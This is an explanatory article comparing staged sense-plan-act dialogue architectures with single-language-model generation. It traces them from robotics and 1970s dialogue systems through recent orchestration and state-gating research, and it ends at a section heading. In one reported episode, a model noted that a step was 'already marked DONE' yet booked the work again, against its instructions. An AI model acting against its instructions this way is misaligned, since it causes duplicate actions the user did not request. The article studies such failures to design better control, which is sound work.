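# Sense-plan-act architectures for conversational agents, compared with generation by a single language model

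## What sense-plan-act means in robotics and in dialogue systems

A conversational agent is a program that talks with a person in ordinary language, by text or by voice, such as an airline's automated phone line, a voice assistant like Siri, or a customer-service chatbot. Engineers build these programs in two broad ways. In a staged architecture, one component works out what the user said or wants, another updates a stored record of the conversation, another chooses what to do next, and the last words the reply. In single-model generation, one language model takes the conversation so far and produces the reply directly.

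The staged design closely resembles sense-plan-act, the pattern that dominated robot control until about 1985. Roboticists then argued for years over whether it worked, and much of that argument also applies to conversation.

### The pattern in robotics

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes sense-plan-act as dividing a robot's controller into three systems. A sensing system translates raw readings, usually from sonar or a camera, into a world model, which is a stored description of the robot's surroundings. A planner uses the world model and a goal to generate a plan. An execution system generates the actions that the plan prescribes. Information travels one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors. Gat compares carrying out a plan to running a computer program, which is easy once somebody has written it. Any intelligence the system has is in the planner, so researchers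 up to the mid-1980s worked almost entirely on planning and world modelling.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticized this arrangement in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, a 1985 laboratory memo published as a paper in 1986. It describes the usual controller as a chain of sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. Builders must make every link before the robot can run. If they later improve one, they must either leave its interfaces alone or rework the neighbouring links too. Brooks also doubted that a single chain could serve a robot with several goals at once. For example, a robot inspecting railway ties should prioritize getting off the tracks when a train is coming, but it must still keep its balance as it moves.

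Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides a robot's control into layers by behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders without hitting things, and level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels progress from building maps to reasoning about how objects behave. The builders make a complete controller for level 0, debug it, and never change it again. They then add a layer for level 1, which can inspect the data in the layer below and replace some of its signals. If a higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower one keeps running and the robot still does something sensible. No central model has to take in every sensor reading. The 1985 memo demonstrates the architecture on a detailed simulation of a robot.

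Results on real robots were mixed. According to Gat, subsumption robots moved around the laboratory quickly while sense-plan-act robots were still computing their plans. But Brooks's followers programmed Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot, to fetch soda cans from offices, and there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that higher layers interfered so deeply with lower ones that a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had made much the same complaint about the sense-plan-act chain. Hartley also reported that behaviours could not reliably coordinate just by sensing the world, because very similar states could mean different things depending on context.

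Gat traces the failures on both sides to internal state, meaning anything the robot stores about the world. They occur when that state stops matching the world. Planning takes time, so the world can change before the plan is finished, and the plan no longer fits. Or one step of a plan turns out unexpectedly and the robot performs the remaining steps in the wrong situation. The mismatched state is then the robot's place in the plan, which is only meaningful if the earlier steps worked. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

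Brooks-style robots store as little state as possible, following the slogan "The world is its own best model." This reduces the risk of acting on outdated information, but the robots must get everything they need from their sensors at the moment they need it, and sensors are unreliable. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth surface and never return, so a wall disappears from the readings and the robot drives into it. A robot that had stored the wall's position a few seconds earlier would have stopped. Gat's remedy, which at least three groups reached more or less independently, was to use separate layers for algorithms that keep no state, those that store memories of the past, and those that use predictions of the future.

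For conversational agents, this diagnosis is more useful than the definition because it turns the debate over whether to keep a model into a choice between two kinds of error.

### Carrying the pattern over to conversation

In a dialogue system, the sensing step is detection, which turns the user's words into structured labels. The planning step consists of a state update, which records new information from the labels, and a decision rule, which chooses the agent's next action. The acting step is response generation, which puts that action into words.

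The field's common labels are intent, slot, frame and dialogue act. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), part of a standard textbook on language processing, uses the request "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday" as an example. The intent is the general task the user wants done, which here is to show flights. A slot is a detail the task requires, with a type that limits what can fill it. In this request, the origin city is Boston, the destination city is San Francisco, the date is Tuesday and the time is morning. The slots for one task make up a frame. A dialogue act is what an utterance does in the conversation, such as informing, requesting, confirming or denying, along with the slots it concerns. If the user asks about a restaurant, "Is it reasonably priced?", the dialogue act is a request to confirm that the price range is moderate. An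 intent usually lasts for many turns, while the dialogue act changes with almost every one.

The conversation state accumulates from turn to turn. In another of the textbook's examples, a user wants a cheaper restaurant, and the state holds one entry, price = cheap. The user then says "Thai food, somewhere downtown", and the state grows to price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre. After the system names a restaurant, the user says "Where is it?", and the state keeps all three entries and adds a request for the address. The decision rule, called the policy in the dialogue literature, uses this state to choose the system's next dialogue act.

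State update does not fit the robotic scheme neatly. Gat assigns building the world model to the sensing system, so a strict translation would put state update under sensing. It fits better under planning because a conversation state usually holds more than a description of the user. It can also include the agent's own unfinished tasks, such as questions it still has to ask.

A larger mismatch is that a conversational agent's replies partly determine its next input, because users answer the questions it asks, whereas a wall stays where it is whatever the robot does next. Builders exploit this in speech recognition. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) describes recognisers that give high probability to city names when the system has just asked "What city are you departing from?" Information then flows from the stored state back to sensing, which Gat's definition excludes.

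Unlike a robot's surroundings, the user of a dialogue system can correct it. Designers therefore have the system repeat what it has understood, either in a direct question ("Is that correct?") or as part of its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"). A direct question is easier to answer with a plain "no", but it slows the conversation down and sounds unnatural. So a system may set thresholds on the speech recogniser's confidence. Below the lowest threshold it asks the user to repeat, above that it confirms directly, higher still it confirms within its next question, and above the highest it does not confirm at all. But corrections can also be misheard. In TOOT, an early system, the recogniser made twice as many word errors on corrections as on other utterances, partly because people who have been misheard start to over-pronounce ("I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston"). This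 finding does not apply to typed conversation.

A dialogue system also rarely executes a long plan without new input. It says one thing and waits, so it has no close equivalent of the runaway robot. Gat's problem of the stale record remains, and people constantly create the conditions for it. In a phone call reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, a client has told a travel agent to book a return on May 15. On learning that this is a Friday, the client says "I would consider staying there an extra day til Sunday," but never says to change the return date. A system that had stored May 15 and missed the hint would keep searching for flights on the wrong day. A system with no memory would fail just as easily, because it could not tell what "it" refers to in "Where is it?"

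### Dialogue systems from the 1970s to 2020

The earliest line of work applied AI planning directly to dialogue. Philosophers, chiefly Austin and Searle, had argued that speaking is a way of acting, such as promising, warning or asking. Bruce suggested in 1975 that a planning program could therefore plan utterances as it plans any other action. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) developed this idea for requests, statements and questions. Planners of the time described each action as an operator, with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. The paper described speech acts in the same way, except that their effects are mainly changes in what the speaker and hearer believe about each other.

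For example, suppose a traveller needs to know a train's departure gate but doesn't. The planner can create a goal of finding out. The traveller believes that the clerk knows the gate, and a sensible theory has to distinguish this from believing that the clerk thinks it is gate 8. The traveller then plans to request that the clerk inform them of the gate, so the question is a request to inform. Cohen and Perrault's initial definitions could not be combined in this way, and they spend much of the paper repairing them. Their program could construct most of the plans in the paper, but they did not address how to put the acts into words or claim that people plan this way.

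Perrault and Allen applied the same planning methods in reverse, starting from an utterance and inferring the plan that would explain it. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023) traces this line of work through James Allen's collaborative problem-solving systems TRAINS and TRIPS to general frameworks such as COLLAGEN and RavenClaw. The work continues in Eva, a system whose dialogue engine is a planner (Cohen and Galescu, *Eva*, 2023). Of all the research on dialogue, this work is closest to sense-plan-act in Gat's sense, because it has an explicit model, an explicit goal and a search for a plan.

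Industry mostly used a different design, in which the system fills the slots of a frame. Bobrow and colleagues built GUS, a travel-planning system, this way in 1977. Planning in such a system is reduced to asking for missing information. Each slot has a prewritten question, which the system skips if an earlier answer has already filled the slot. When it has enough information, it queries the database and reports back. Rules on particular slots can do a little more, for instance copying a flight's destination into the city field of a hotel booking. Intent detection could also be simple, since a handwritten pattern that matches "wake me" or "set an alarm" is enough to recognise one intent. Jurafsky and Martin write that this was the dominant industrial design for over 30 years, and that phone assistants such as Siri adopted it around 2010.

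Larsson and Traum (2000), in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit*, tried to get the flexibility of planning without making the system hard to follow. Of the two older approaches they discuss, structural dialogue-state systems move the conversation through a fixed network, and all the system's information is implicit in its current node. This suits short scripted exchanges. Plan-based systems allow freer conversation but are hard to build and understand. Larsson and Traum instead use an information state, which is an explicit record with several parts, and the designer writes rules for when and how it changes.

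Their example has a private part, with the agent's beliefs and agenda, and a shared part, with agreed facts, the questions under discussion, and the latest move. Suppose the first item on the agenda is to ask where the user wants to go.

- A selection rule sees that item and chooses an "ask" move, and the system says "Where do you want to go?"
- An update rule then checks two conditions: that the latest move was an "ask", and that the top of the agenda was to raise that question. Both hold, so the rule removes the item from the agenda and adds the question to those under discussion.
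- The user says "Malvern". Another rule checks that this answers the topmost open question, closes the question, and adds the answer to the agreed facts.

A person can read these rules and work out why the record contains what it does. The toolkit also lets a control module run the parts in sequence or asynchronously, so even here designers did not have to use the one-way chain.

These systems generally kept a single description of the conversation and treated it as true. Around the turn of the century, researchers began to choose actions using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, such as a large one for ending with the right slots filled and a small penalty for each extra question. The first models, Markov decision processes, assumed that the system could observe the state exactly. *Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) explains that this assumption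 fails because a system cannot be certain of the user's goal, or even of what the user just said. Later models, partially observable Markov decision processes, keep probabilities over the possible states instead. In Gat's terms, keeping the record while tracking how far to trust it is a third option. Researchers applied these models mostly to small slot-filling tasks.

By the mid-2010s, the parts had settled into what most people in the field call a modular pipeline. A speech recogniser passes text to an understanding component, which extracts the slots and the dialogue act. A state tracker maintains the record, a policy chooses the next act, a generator words it, and a synthesiser speaks it. Machine learning replaced handwritten rules in one component after another, though Jurafsky and Martin noted in 2021 that most commercial systems were still hybrids built on the GUS architecture. These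 systems occupy much of a numbered chapter in the 2021 draft of their textbook but had moved to an appendix by the January 2026 draft.

### The name, and the alternative

Dialogue papers rarely use the term sense-plan-act. They refer to pipelines, to modular or state-based systems, and more recently to orchestrated systems, in which a program outside the language model tracks which step the conversation has reached and gives the model instructions for that step. Research on dialogue and robotics sometimes overlaps. For instance, *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, a 2019 paper that uses an automated planner to generate large dialogue agents from compact specifications, suggests extending the method to robots.

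*Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)* (Wallis, 2021) proposes a scripting language for telephone systems and contrasts older AI systems that "sense, model, plan and act" with the behaviour-based robots that overtook them. Wallis likens ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot that matched keywords in the user's sentence and turned them into a response, to the reactive layers of a modern robot. Such a program can respond to whatever has just arrived but cannot commit to anything longer, even a knock-knock joke, which takes five turns. Wallis proposes using plans without planning. The designer writes a library of plans, and the system picks one according to what the user says and manages how long to stick with it. On this view, critics of plan-based dialogue often blame plans when the slow part is computing them from scratch. That seems right, and it explains how GUS could succeed while planners stayed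 in the laboratory, since a list of questions for empty slots is also a plan written in advance.

Single-model generation developed separately, from chatbots that learned from recorded conversations. Given the tokens so far, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, $P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$. To produce a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete. Researchers began treating conversation this way around 2011, first as a kind of translation from the user's turn to the system's, and soon with the whole conversation so far as the input. In single-model generation, the model takes its instructions and the conversation as input and outputs the reply, and no outside program keeps state or chooses the next step.

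A single-model dialogue system can still work through separate stages in its output. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, contrasts the four-module pipeline with a single neural model that does all four jobs. In the version Zhang describes, each turn still goes from the conversation history to a written record of the user's constraints, then to a database result, then to the response.

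A language model on its own also does not fit neatly into either of Gat's two kinds of failure. It has no separate record to fall out of date, and unlike the robot that forgot the wall, it still has the full transcript, at least while the conversation fits in its input. But at every turn it has to work out again from that transcript that the client now wants to fly home on Sunday.

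## How a staged system and a single language model each handle one turn

A staged architecture gets from the user's words to a reply in four computations:

$$d_t = D(u_t, s_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, d_t)$$

$$a_t = P(s_t)$$

$$r_t = G(a_t, s_t)$$

The subscript $t$ is the turn number, $u_t$ is the user's latest words, and $s_{t-1}$ is the conversation state from the previous turn. Detection ($D$) produces the label $d_t$, state update ($U$) produces the new state $s_t$, the decision rule ($P$) chooses the action $a_t$, and response generation ($G$) writes the reply $r_t$. In the earlier restaurant conversation, where the user asks for somewhere cheap and then for Thai food downtown, $s_{t-1}$ contains only the price, $d_t$ contains the food and the area, and $s_t$ contains all three.

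Single-model generation needs one formula:

$$r_t \sim p(r \mid I, u_1, r_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

$I$ is the system prompt, the instructions that the developer wrote in advance. After it comes the whole conversation, up to and including the user's latest words. The model gives every possible reply $r$ a probability $p$, and $\sim$ means that the program draws one reply according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

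The state $s_t$ is a bottleneck in the staged formulas because the decision rule uses nothing else. If the user mentions that a guest uses a wheelchair but the state has no field for access, the system picks a restaurant without that information. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) describes this weakness in older systems. Many of them did not use the whole conversation at each turn and relied on the understanding module to pass on whatever mattered, so errors in one module spread to the next. A single model still has the wheelchair remark in its input, although nothing guarantees that the remark will affect its choice.

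Published systems often pass more information to the component that writes the reply than a strict staged design would. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a clinical triage assistant using only two functions, where $\delta(q, w)$ computes the next state and $\lambda(q, w)$ computes the reply. Here $q$ is the current state and $w$ is the user's message together with the earlier chat, so $\lambda$ receives the user's actual words. But $\delta$ combines detection with choosing the next state, so the formula doesn't separate misreading the user from applying a bad rule.

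The equals signs in the staged formulas hold only for stages run by fixed code. If a language model performs detection, $d_t$ is also sampled, and the same words could get a different label on another run. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) formalizes this with an agentic machine, in which one deterministic function builds a prompt from the current state and another computes the next state from the old state and the model's output. Chance enters only when the machine queries the model. A single-model chatbot also fits this definition, with the transcript as its state and a transition that only appends the newest messages. Both designs therefore have a state in this broad sense, but they differ in what it contains and in how extensively code processes the model's output before storing it.

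### An agent that guides a robot's teacher

Garcia, Cocola and Aceta (2026), in *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment*, built both designs for the same job. An operator teaches a robot arm to pick and place objects by moving them by hand from a picking zone to a placing zone. The robot later generalises from a series of these demonstrations. The dialogue agent keeps the recording in order and answers questions, such as how many demonstrations the operator has done. The operator talks through a headset, a speech recogniser converts the speech to text, and the agent returns a command for the robot and a spoken reply for the operator.

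The agent chooses from six actions. It can start or end a series, start or end a demonstration, confirm that the picking zone is ready (all the pieces are in it and the placing zone is empty), or choose "no action", mainly when the operator asks a question. The operator must start a series, prepare the picking zone, and then start and end demonstrations in a loop until there are enough before ending the series.

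The staged version deals with each utterance in three steps:

1. A language model reads the chat history and the operator's latest words, and names the intended action.
2. Hand-written code compares this action with an object called DemonstrationState, which records how far the process has got. If the conditions for the action hold, the code moves the state on. Otherwise the state stays as it was.
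3. A second model call writes the reply. Its input includes the operator's words, the intended action, the verdict of the check and the current state.

The first call can read the chat history but cannot add to it, so its labels do not clutter the record that the second call uses. In step 2, the deterministic agent checks conditions with code, but one condition depends on a neural network's judgement. To find out whether the picking zone is ready, the program sends a camera image to a vision-language model, asks whether the relevant objects are there, and treats a "yes" as fact.

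This design differs from the four formulas in that detection uses the chat history instead of the old state, and response generation also gets the operator's own words. The decision rule is also very small. It only accepts or refuses what the first model call proposed, whereas the rule in GUS, the 1977 travel planner, chose which question to ask next. Most of the choice about what to do therefore happens in detection.

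The single-prompt version makes one call per turn. Its prompt covers the assistant's role, the robot's working environment, example exchanges and style. It also lists the permitted actions, the conditions for each, and how to respond if a condition is not met. These rules, which the staged agent has in code, are written as sentences. Like the staged agent, the model outputs an action for the robot followed by a reply for the operator. Before the call, a vision model examines the workspace, and the program inserts its yes-or-no answer into the operator's message. The vision model does not keep state or pick the next step, so this is still single-model generation.

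In the formula, a single model conditions on the whole conversation, but this agent's program drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds a token limit. The model may then have only the recent messages to work from.

Garcia and colleagues ran both versions at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable token. This makes the output nearly repeatable but doesn't prevent forbidden answers. With every model they tried, the staged agent chose the right action more often on average. The models had 3 to 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

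### "I'm done"

Garcia and colleagues tested their agents with short, vague inputs such as "I'm done" and with order errors such as ending a series while a demonstration is still running. The following illustration combines these two examples. It follows the published design, but the fields of the state object, the numbers and the replies are invented. It also assumes that the robot receives "no action" whenever the code refuses something.

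The operator has recorded two demonstrations and is partway through a third. After moving the last piece, the operator says "I'm done", which could mean the end of this demonstration or of the whole series. The table shows the state before the remark and the state after it for each label that detection might return.

| | Before | After, if the label is "end demonstration" | After, if the label is "end series" |
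|---|---|---|---|
| Series open | yes | yes | yes |
| Demonstration running | yes | no | yes |
| Demonstrations completed | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Picking zone checked for this run | yes | no | yes |
| Verdict of the code | | allowed | refused |
| Command to the robot | | end demonstration | no action |

If the label is "end demonstration", the second model call might produce "Third demonstration saved. Do you want to record another?" An operator who meant to end the whole series says no and loses one turn. If the label is "end series", the code rejects the action because a demonstration is running, and the reply might be "The demonstration is still running. Shall I end it first?" The operator again loses only one turn, even though detection picked an action that was not allowed.

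Detection could also return "no action", treating the remark as chat. The code would accept this result, so the state would stay the same and the recording would continue after the operator left. The second model call can also fail, by telling the operator that the series is finished when only the demonstration is. The state object would still be right, and the next turn would start from a correct record, but the operator might already have left.

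None of the six actions is a request for clarification. The agent can ask a question in its reply, but detection must return a single label, so it cannot indicate that the remark had two plausible meanings. The older spoken systems with confidence thresholds handled such uncertainty by confirming with the user before acting on a middling score.

The check helped in this example because only one of the two meanings was allowed. After the demonstration ends, the operator might put the pieces back in the picking zone and say "I'm done" again, meaning either that the zone is ready for another run or that the series is over. Both meanings are allowed then, so the check cannot catch a wrong choice. If detection wrongly picks "end series", the series closes. Garcia and colleagues list rolling back a step as future work.

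The single-prompt agent has enough information to handle the first "I'm done" well. The prompt gives the order of the steps, and the recent messages show that a demonstration started and has not ended. The agent could end the demonstration and ask about the series in the same reply. The prompt makes it less likely to output "end series" instead, but if it does, no code in the dialogue agent stops the command from reaching the robot. The mistake would also enter the transcript, so the model's input on the next turn would include its own statement that the series was over. Any count the model gives, such as "that was your third", comes from the transcript, which may no longer include the earliest messages.

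### Who performs each step

$D$, $U$, $P$ and $G$ can each be hand-written code, a model trained for that one job, or a general language model with a prompt.

The oldest way to detect a user's intent is a hand-written pattern, and trained classifiers came next. In the setup that Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe, developers trained the understanding module on utterances labelled with a domain and an intent, and the decision module separately on conversation states and dialogue acts. A language model with a prompt needs no such training set and can recognize "I'm done" even if no one has listed the phrase.

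Code usually performs the state update. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, use an unusually strict version for an agent that carries out a project one requested step at a time. A model call matches each user request to a step of the project. Code then determines whether that step is cancelled, done, blocked (because an earlier step is missing) or still to do. It marks a step done only if there is a receipt, such as a line containing the right completion code and the current work-order number. If the agent only writes that it has finished the step, the status does not change.

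Once code holds a correct state, the developer still has to decide how it should affect the reply, which the notation $G(a_t, s_t)$ doesn't specify. Zhang and colleagues compare four options of increasing strength. The model can get only the transcript, a checklist of every step's status, or a one-line directive stating what that status implies for the current request. In the strongest option, a gate also refuses any action that breaks the rules.

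In one of their episodes, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user brought up the delivery insurance again, giving a new work-order number but not asking to redo it. The instructions for such cases were to confirm that the step was done and not book anything.

- With the transcript alone, the model booked the work a second time.
- With the checklist, it remarked that the step was "already marked DONE" and booked it anyway.
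- With the directive, it booked nothing.
- With the gate it also received the directive and again booked nothing, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

This is a single episode with one model, but it shows that storing a correct state and getting a model to act on it are separate problems. The staged agent of Garcia and colleagues uses two of these strengths at once. Code decides whether the state advances, while the model that writes the reply is only told the result.

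The decision rule varies more than any other part. In the customer-support agents of *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), code picks the next step of the procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tests an orchestrator that uses a language model to pick it. For robots, *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses language models for both the decision and the state update.

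A single system can word its replies in more than one way. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) models a gym assistant with a greeting state, an idle state and three states that answer questions. The assistant uses prewritten text to answer questions about training plans and nutrition, and a language model to answer everything else.

| System | Detection | State update | Decision rule | Response generation |
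|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older modules described by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | trained model | trained model, together with detection | trained model | templates or trained model |
| Staged agent of Garcia and colleagues | language model | code, plus a vision model for the picking zone | code | language model |
| Gated agent of Zhang and colleagues | language model | code, from receipts | language model acts, code can refuse | language model |
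| Code-branching agent of Balaji and colleagues | language model, which collects the details that tools need | code | code between steps, language model within a step | language model |
| Orchestrated agent of Dennis and colleagues | no separate step | code, which records the current step | language model at each fork | language model |
| Robot controller of Yoneda and colleagues | no separate step | language model | language model | none, since the output is robot code |

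### Models that write out a state

A language model can also write a state in the same output as its answer, like the single neural model that Zhang describes. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained a small model to do this in 2020. On each turn it writes the conversation state, then the action, then the reply:

$$s_t \sim p(s \mid h_t)$$

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid h_t, s_t, b_t)$$

$$r_t \sim p(r \mid h_t, s_t, b_t, a_t)$$

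Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far. Between the first line and the second, a program uses the state to query a database, and $b_t$ summarises the result, for example how many restaurants matched. The reply contains placeholders for details such as names, which the program can fill in.

These formulas do not include the old state $s_{t-1}$, so the model does not carry over last turn's mistake. In the staged formulas, a wrong entry persists until something corrects it.

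Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, get a similar effect from a prompt with worked examples and no further training. Their agents do simulated household, shopping and crafting tasks and do not converse. At each step a single model call writes the goal, the current state, a thought and an action, and a program passes only the action to the simulator. In a household task the output might be:

- goal: put a clean tomato in the fridge
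- current location: countertop 2
- current inventory: none
- thought: I have found the tomato and now need to take it
- action: take tomato 1

The model sees its previous states because its earlier outputs stay in the input, but no program checks them while the agent runs. Rozanov and Rei later compared the states with those from a rule-based tracker and found that 88% were right with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones.

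*State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025) uses a similar method for dialogue with video-game characters that trade with the player. The prompt describes the states of a trade and the conditions for moving between them, and the model must identify the previous state and include it in its response.

Statler, a system by Yoneda and colleagues, normally uses two separately prompted models and keeps the state in outside memory, though people sometimes group it with these systems. For example, a user tells a robot arm to put a cyan block on a yellow block. The state lists the cyan block as dirty and the yellow one as clean. The reader model takes the state and the request and writes code that moves the block. The code also triggers the writer model, which produces the new state. This must record that the cyan block is on the yellow one and that the yellow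 block is now dirty.

The writer picked this up from examples in its prompt and general knowledge from training, rather than from a coded rule. This saves the designer work but can produce unintended rules. Yoneda and colleagues found that the system sometimes marked the lower block as dirty even when the block on top was clean.

Statler-Unified is the only variant that uses a single model to write both the action and the resulting state, and it writes the action first. Each token depends only on what comes before it, so the state can only help on the next step. StateAct writes the state before the action, so the state can influence that action.

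In the "I'm done" example, a single model prompted in the StateAct style would write something like "series open, third demonstration running" immediately before choosing. This would put the relevant fact next to the decision instead of several messages back, but there would still be no code to block a wrong choice.

### Who chooses the branch

Most procedures have branches, and an orchestrator can choose one by running code or by making another model call. These methods can fail in different ways.

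Code can choose the next step when the user's answer comes from a small fixed set. *DuIVRS-2* (2026) describes an automated phone system that checks business details by following a graph whose states are questions. A "yes" to the question about the business's name leads to the next question, while an answer that the shop has closed leads straight to the end of the conversation. The paper also uses the valid paths through this graph to synthesise new sample dialogues.

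Balaji and colleagues write each business procedure as a graph of tasks. Each node contains a task description, the tools the agent may call there, and the conditions for moving on. In a loan application, the risk assessment node has a tool that returns a riskLevel. The procedure goes to node 7 if the riskLevel is "acceptable" and to node 8 if it is "high". The orchestrator evaluates these conditions in Python after each tool call, then replaces the model's prompt and tools with those for the new node. The language model talks to the applicant, collects the details and calls the tool, but does not choose the next node.

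Even when code chooses the branch, a wrong value can lead it to the wrong node. Balaji and colleagues found agents copying an example value from a tool's description instead of using the one the customer had given, such as a credit score of 700 instead of 720.

Dennis and colleagues built their orchestrated agent with LangGraph, a widely used framework for running language models through a graph of steps. In their travel-booking procedure, the agent needs a destination, dates, the number of travellers and a budget. After it asks about the trip, an extra model call reads the conversation and picks one of four branches: information is missing, something is unclear, everything is there, or the user is giving up. The orchestrator then inserts the instructions for the step it reaches. Its stored state contains the conversation history, the current step and some metrics, but no field for the budget.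 The model therefore has to judge from the conversation whether the user has given one, whereas GUS would have checked whether the budget slot was full.

This arrangement can fail at the fork. Dennis and colleagues describe the orchestrator taking a default branch after the model misjudged the conversation, and cases where more than one exit fitted. Code that tests whether riskLevel equals "high" avoids both problems, but code cannot test whether a customer is "having second thoughts", the condition for one exit at a later fork. A model has to interpret the customer's words, and the designer can only choose how much to leave to it. Garcia and colleagues have a model interpret the operator's words and code decide whether the result is allowed, using facts that the wording cannot change.

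This difference limits what an experiment on orchestrators can show. Dennis and colleagues expect their findings to extend to systems that insert instructions step by step and choose branches through additional model calls. The orchestrator of Balaji and colleagues is not such a system, because its code chooses the branch from tool results. The two baselines are more alike, since both put the whole procedure into one prompt. Balaji and colleagues write the branches as if-then statements and list the tools for every node. They call this the Static-Prompt Agent (SPA), an abbreviation unrelated to sense-plan-act. Dennis and colleagues turn the graph into numbered steps with routes between them, and add rules such as not mentioning the step numbers to the user. Their largest procedure, an insurance claim with 55 steps, takes about 4,000 tokens.

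One graph can branch both by fixed rules and by model calls. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs language-model tasks such as code generation and question answering through state machines with a replaceable decision rule, $\pi(s, \mathcal{T}_s, B) \to e$. The rule takes the current state $s$, the transitions $\mathcal{T}_s$ available from it, and the stored history $B$, and returns an event $e$ that triggers one of the transitions. It can be a set of fixed rules or a model call. When the rule uses a model, the prompt lists only the available transitions, and if there is only one, the program takes it without calling the model.

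For the first "I'm done", this would leave detection with only "end demonstration" and "no action", so it could not select the forbidden meaning. "No action" has to stay on the list, or the program would end the demonstration whenever the operator asked a question.

Some systems combine fixed rules in code with a model's output in a single decision. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot in which a program runs a graph of 12 states. In most of the opening states, the program calls a model to assess whether the conversation is ready to move on. In the state where the chatbot asks how the user is feeling, the code also requires at least two messages from the user before moving on, whatever the model's assessment.

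## The case for keeping state and decisions outside the language model

The therapy chatbot's program overrides its model until the user has sent at least two messages. Some researchers would go much further. They accept that a language model is the best tool for interpreting what a user says, and usually for wording the reply, but they want the conversation state tracked and the next action chosen by rules that a person can read and a computer applies the same way every time. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, who build chatbot software at Rasa, write in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) that developers should not trust a language model to keep track of a procedure's steps and branches.

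One reason to keep state and decisions outside the language model is that developers can't look them up inside it. *DialFork* (2026), a paper on agents that stray from their procedures, notes that most conversational systems leave their steps and transitions implicit in the instructions or the business process. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) notes that language models expose no explicit record of what the user wants. If a single-model agent gets a customer's budget wrong, the developer therefore has no budget field to correct.

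### Rules over an information state

*Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (Maraev, Berman and Larsson, 2025) updates Larsson and Traum's information-state approach. The record again has a private part, which also holds a longer plan, and a shared part, which holds a stack of questions under discussion. The system deals with the newest question first.

Their example is an assistant with access to a lecture timetable. When a user asks where the lecture is, the assistant has a plan: find out the course, find out the day, then look up the room. Two of its rules determine much of what happens next.

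- An update rule, `integrate_sys_ask`, applies if the system spoke last and asked something. It puts that question on top of the stack and leaves the rest of the record alone.
- A selection rule applies if a question is on the stack and the system knows the answer. It makes giving that answer a possible next move.

At first the stack holds only the question about the room. The system has no answer yet, so the selection rule does not apply. Following its plan, the system asks which course the user means, and the update rule puts this question above the one about the room. The user's reply, "Dialogue Systems 2", answers the top question, so other rules add the course to the shared facts and take the question off the stack. The same happens with the day. The system then queries the database and gets room G212. The question about the room is on top again, and the system now has the answer, so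 it replies.

Neither rule is specific to lectures. Maraev and colleagues keep general rules about questions and answers separate from domain knowledge, so a developer who adds a domain writes only its plans, vocabulary and database access. They handle quick routines, such as taking turns or spelling out a name, with statecharts, which are diagrams of states and transitions in which several states can be active at once.

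They also use a language model, but to write the domain description in advance rather than to talk to the user. Larsson had earlier named this approach "pre-generative" conversational AI. They argue that with guardrails, the filters and checks that developers put around a model, the user is still interacting with a language model, and nobody can guarantee that the guardrails will always work. They gave GPT-4o the lecture conversation and the type definitions for a domain and a database, and asked it for code that would support the conversation. The code passed their automated tests without errors.

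GPT-4o's code declared courses, days and rooms as one sort of thing, "course", so the assistant would treat "Thursday" as a relevant answer to "Which course?" The database GPT-4o wrote also contained only one fact, the one in the example conversation. Maraev and colleagues call this a toy demonstration and suggest that more example conversations could fix the problem with sorts. The main attraction of drafting code in advance is that a person can find such a mistake in two dozen lines before any user meets it. But somebody has to read the code, because it passed the tests despite the mistake.

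The paper leaves empirical evaluation to future work. It shows that the rules can run, but not that users get what they want more often. The nearest test of the general idea is in *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (Saedi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). Their system stores an information state, uses a fixed strategy to choose each move, and calls a language model for the language processing. Part of the state holds preferences that no slot covers, such as the wheelchair remark in the earlier restaurant example, and the system uses these to rank the places it finds. On MultiWOZ 2.2, a standard collection of written conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and the like, the system got the maximum score both for finding suitable places and for completing the task. But Saedi and colleagues tested only conversations that stay within one domain. A conversation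 that moves from a hotel to a train and back would be a harder test of the stored record.

### Genie Worksheets

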